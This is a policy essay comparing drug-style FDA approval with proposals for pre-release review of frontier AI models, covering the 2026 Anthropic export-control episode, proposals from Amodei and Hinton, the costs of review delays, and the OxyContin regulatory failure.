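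Ten days later the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get a model cleared.

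The libertarian Cato Institute published its criticism on 17 July. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) opposes a formal FDA for AI, arguing that the companies it regulated would gain influence over the agency, politicians would use it to punish firms they disliked, and nobody could predict its decisions. Londoño considers retaliation especially likely because AI models produce text and images that can offend people in power.

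Londoño nevertheless considered the informal system worse in some ways than the formal one. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, follows an established procedure and answers to Congress. Londoño found none of these protections in the Fable case. Another company had warned of a way around the model's safeguards, the government relied on verbal evidence, and the public learned of the claims from the press. Anthropic had tested the model with officials and said the officials had assured it that the model was safe.

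The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to act. It would accept a temporary presidential power to restrict a model if the government had to disclose its decisions and companies could challenge them in court. So a group that distrusts regulation and one that usually favours it both prefer written rules.

The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.

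On a podcast of 6 October, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for drug-style approval of AI. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported the proposal in English, and two Chinese outlets gave more of his reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that drug companies must convince the FDA before selling a new drug, a process that costs around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should have to do at least as much. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that Hinton does not want AI stopped, because it is too useful in science, medicine and education. The aim is to move the burden of proof to developers, who now release models first and deal with accidents later.

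Almost no one except the largest developers could pay the billion dollars. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a few large firms, so the expense might even make the regulator's job easier, but it would also shield those firms from competition.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposals. In June he compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and took the aviation regulator as the example to follow. Outside testers would have to examine every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. The four risks do not include companion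 bots, sexual deepfakes or confident falsehoods.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while Anthropic's self-imposed limit is 14 days.

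Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators in September, and the objection applies directly to this plan. Karpf argues that a seller should not design its own oversight, and that Amodei's proposals all happen to suit Anthropic. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Banks also have on-site supervisors, as Amodei had pointed out, but they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

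The November plan would address part of this by providing for the evaluators in law. A rule isn't bad just because it benefits the company proposing it. But the law would still have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluators, and a seller's influence would do the most damage in those details.

### What delay costs

Opponents of mandatory approval are right that delaying a drug can cause deaths, as the streptomycin shortage did. Newspapers report deaths caused by approved drugs but seldom the deaths of people waiting for one, so regulators have a reason to approve drugs too slowly.

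The AI delays under discussion are much shorter than those for drugs.

| What has to wait | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A drug candidate, for testing and approval | 7 to 8 years, typically | Amodei |
| A covered frontier model, for government access before wider release | Up to 30 days | Levi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, between its limited release and approval of a broad one | 12 days | Center for American Progress |
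| A new Claude model, before Anthropic may use it to improve the next | 14 days | Parekh |
| Any frontier model, before such use under the proposed law | 60 to 90 days | Parekh |

Amodei wants drug approval to become faster even while AI slows down. Regulators could, for example, accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. That may look inconsistent, but the two kinds of delay cost different amounts. Suppose that a review takes *d* months and that the product would bring a benefit *b* in each of them, over and above what people already have. Suppose also that the review has a chance *c* of preventing a harm of size *H*. Then the review is worth the wait if

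*c* × *H* > *d* × *b*

*b* was very large for cisplatin in the 1970s, because most men whose testicular cancer had spread would have died without it. When a company updates a chatbot, *b* is only the improvement over the previous version, which stays on sale during the review. Other things being equal, a first treatment for an untreatable illness should therefore pass review faster than a routine update.

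The quality of the test also matters a great deal under this rule. If the test would miss the fault, *c* is close to zero and even a short delay is wasted.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises a different concern, that limits on release could slow US developers and help their Chinese rivals. A 12-day wait could hardly do that. A review as long as the FDA's certainly would, because open-weight models catch up with the frontier in under a year, so the model would be obsolete long before anyone could buy it. Any proposal for drug-style approval of frontier models therefore has to combine the FDA's power to refuse approval with a much shorter review.

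Uncertainty also harms customers. A business can plan around a fixed 30-day period, but customers who relied on Fable had no warning in June that it would become unavailable and no date for its return.

### Follow-up studies that companies did not finish

The FDA often approves a drug on incomplete evidence and has the company promise further studies. In some fields it approves most new drugs based on stand-in measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, so the later studies may be the first to show whether patients live longer.

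Companies never deliver many of those studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) and submitted another 8 for review. The other 51 were still outstanding five years after the drugs went on sale.

Once a drug is earning money, its maker has little to gain from a study that might count against it. According to the AI Now Institute, the regulator's power is also greatest just before approval and drops sharply afterwards. This is a problem for proposals to release an AI system now and study its harms later. Drug companies have been allowed to sell drugs on similar terms, and they mostly did not do the promised studies on time, even though drugs have a stronger regulator than AI does.

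Promised follow-up studies might be easier to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug company may not need another approval for years, but a frontier developer releases a new model every few months. A regulator with the power to block releases could hold back the next model until the developer had finished the studies it promised on the last one.

### How the gatekeepers failed with opioids

The worst recent failure of medical gatekeeping involved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller that regulators approved and doctors prescribed. Purdue Pharma began selling it in the United States in 1996. The FDA-approved label said the slow release was believed to make abuse less likely, although no trial had shown this. Purdue's sales staff told doctors that patients seldom became addicted.

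Much of the support for that claim came from a five-sentence letter that Porter and Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had reviewed the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one dose of an opioid and found four documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. That finding is almost no evidence about people who take the pills at home for months, but hundreds of later articles cited the letter.

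The benefit was overstated as well. Opioids work well after surgery and for cancer pain, and doctors still need them. But Purdue also promoted OxyContin for chronic pain such as backache, though nobody had shown that it kept working for such pain. In a year-long trial of 240 patients with chronic back, hip or knee pain, published in 2018, Krebs and colleagues found that those on opioids functioned no better than those on ordinary painkillers and were in slightly more pain. As with kanamycin, doctors had prescribed the drug because the condition was serious, without evidence that it helped.

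Prescription opioids also harmed people other than the patients. People who misused the pills often got them from a friend or relative, babies were born dependent on them, and some users moved on to heroin and illegal fentanyl. More than 700,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2022. Illegal fentanyl caused most of the recent deaths, so not all of the total can be attributed to prescribing, but the epidemic began with prescribing.

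In 2007, 11 years after OxyContin went on sale, a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the drug's risk of addiction. The FDA, doctors and pharmacists could all have refused the drug, but too much of what they knew about it came from the company selling it. An FDA official who had overseen the drug's review later went to work for Purdue, which is the kind of move Karpf expects embedded evaluators to make.

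Buyers of AI systems are in a similar position because most of the evidence about a new model comes from the company that made it. Creating an agency would not by itself change that. The AI Now Institute notes that fees from drug companies help pay for the FDA's reviews, and that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies, which gives them some leverage. An AI regulator would need independent funding and would have to run its own tests.

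### Who decides without a stake in the sale

Several people and bodies now have some say over whether a frontier model goes on sale.

| Who | Interest in the outcome | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | Earns the revenue | Complete |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | No share of sales, but need the developer's permission to see the model | None |
| The Commerce Department's testing centre | No share of sales | None under the June order |
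| The White House | Political | Has used export controls |
| The European Commission's AI Office | No share of sales | Can restrict a model in the EU, but does not approve models before sale |

In the United States, only those with a stake in the outcome can stop the release of an AI model. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges as saying that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, so it is not a mouthpiece, but its criticism does not stop a release.

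The testing centre is the natural body to make an independent decision, but it has been losing independence. Its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Center for American Progress worries that a president with unwritten powers over releases could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, or give one party early access before an election, though it has no evidence that either has happened.

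A law could give the centre power of its own, but how much would depend on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would make a federal evaluation compulsory before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would be no obstacle. The framework also relied on an industry of private assessors that does not yet exist. The Institute thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five developers to cover. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, so cost is unlikely to prevent the government from hiring a few hundred AI examiners.

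Even an independent regulator with enough staff could decide only whether a companion bot may be sold, not whether a particular lonely teenager should have one. In medicine, a doctor who has met the patient makes that second decision and is accountable for the result. For a chatbot, either the parents or the company decides. Parents know their child but seldom understand the product, while the company understands it but also profits from its use.
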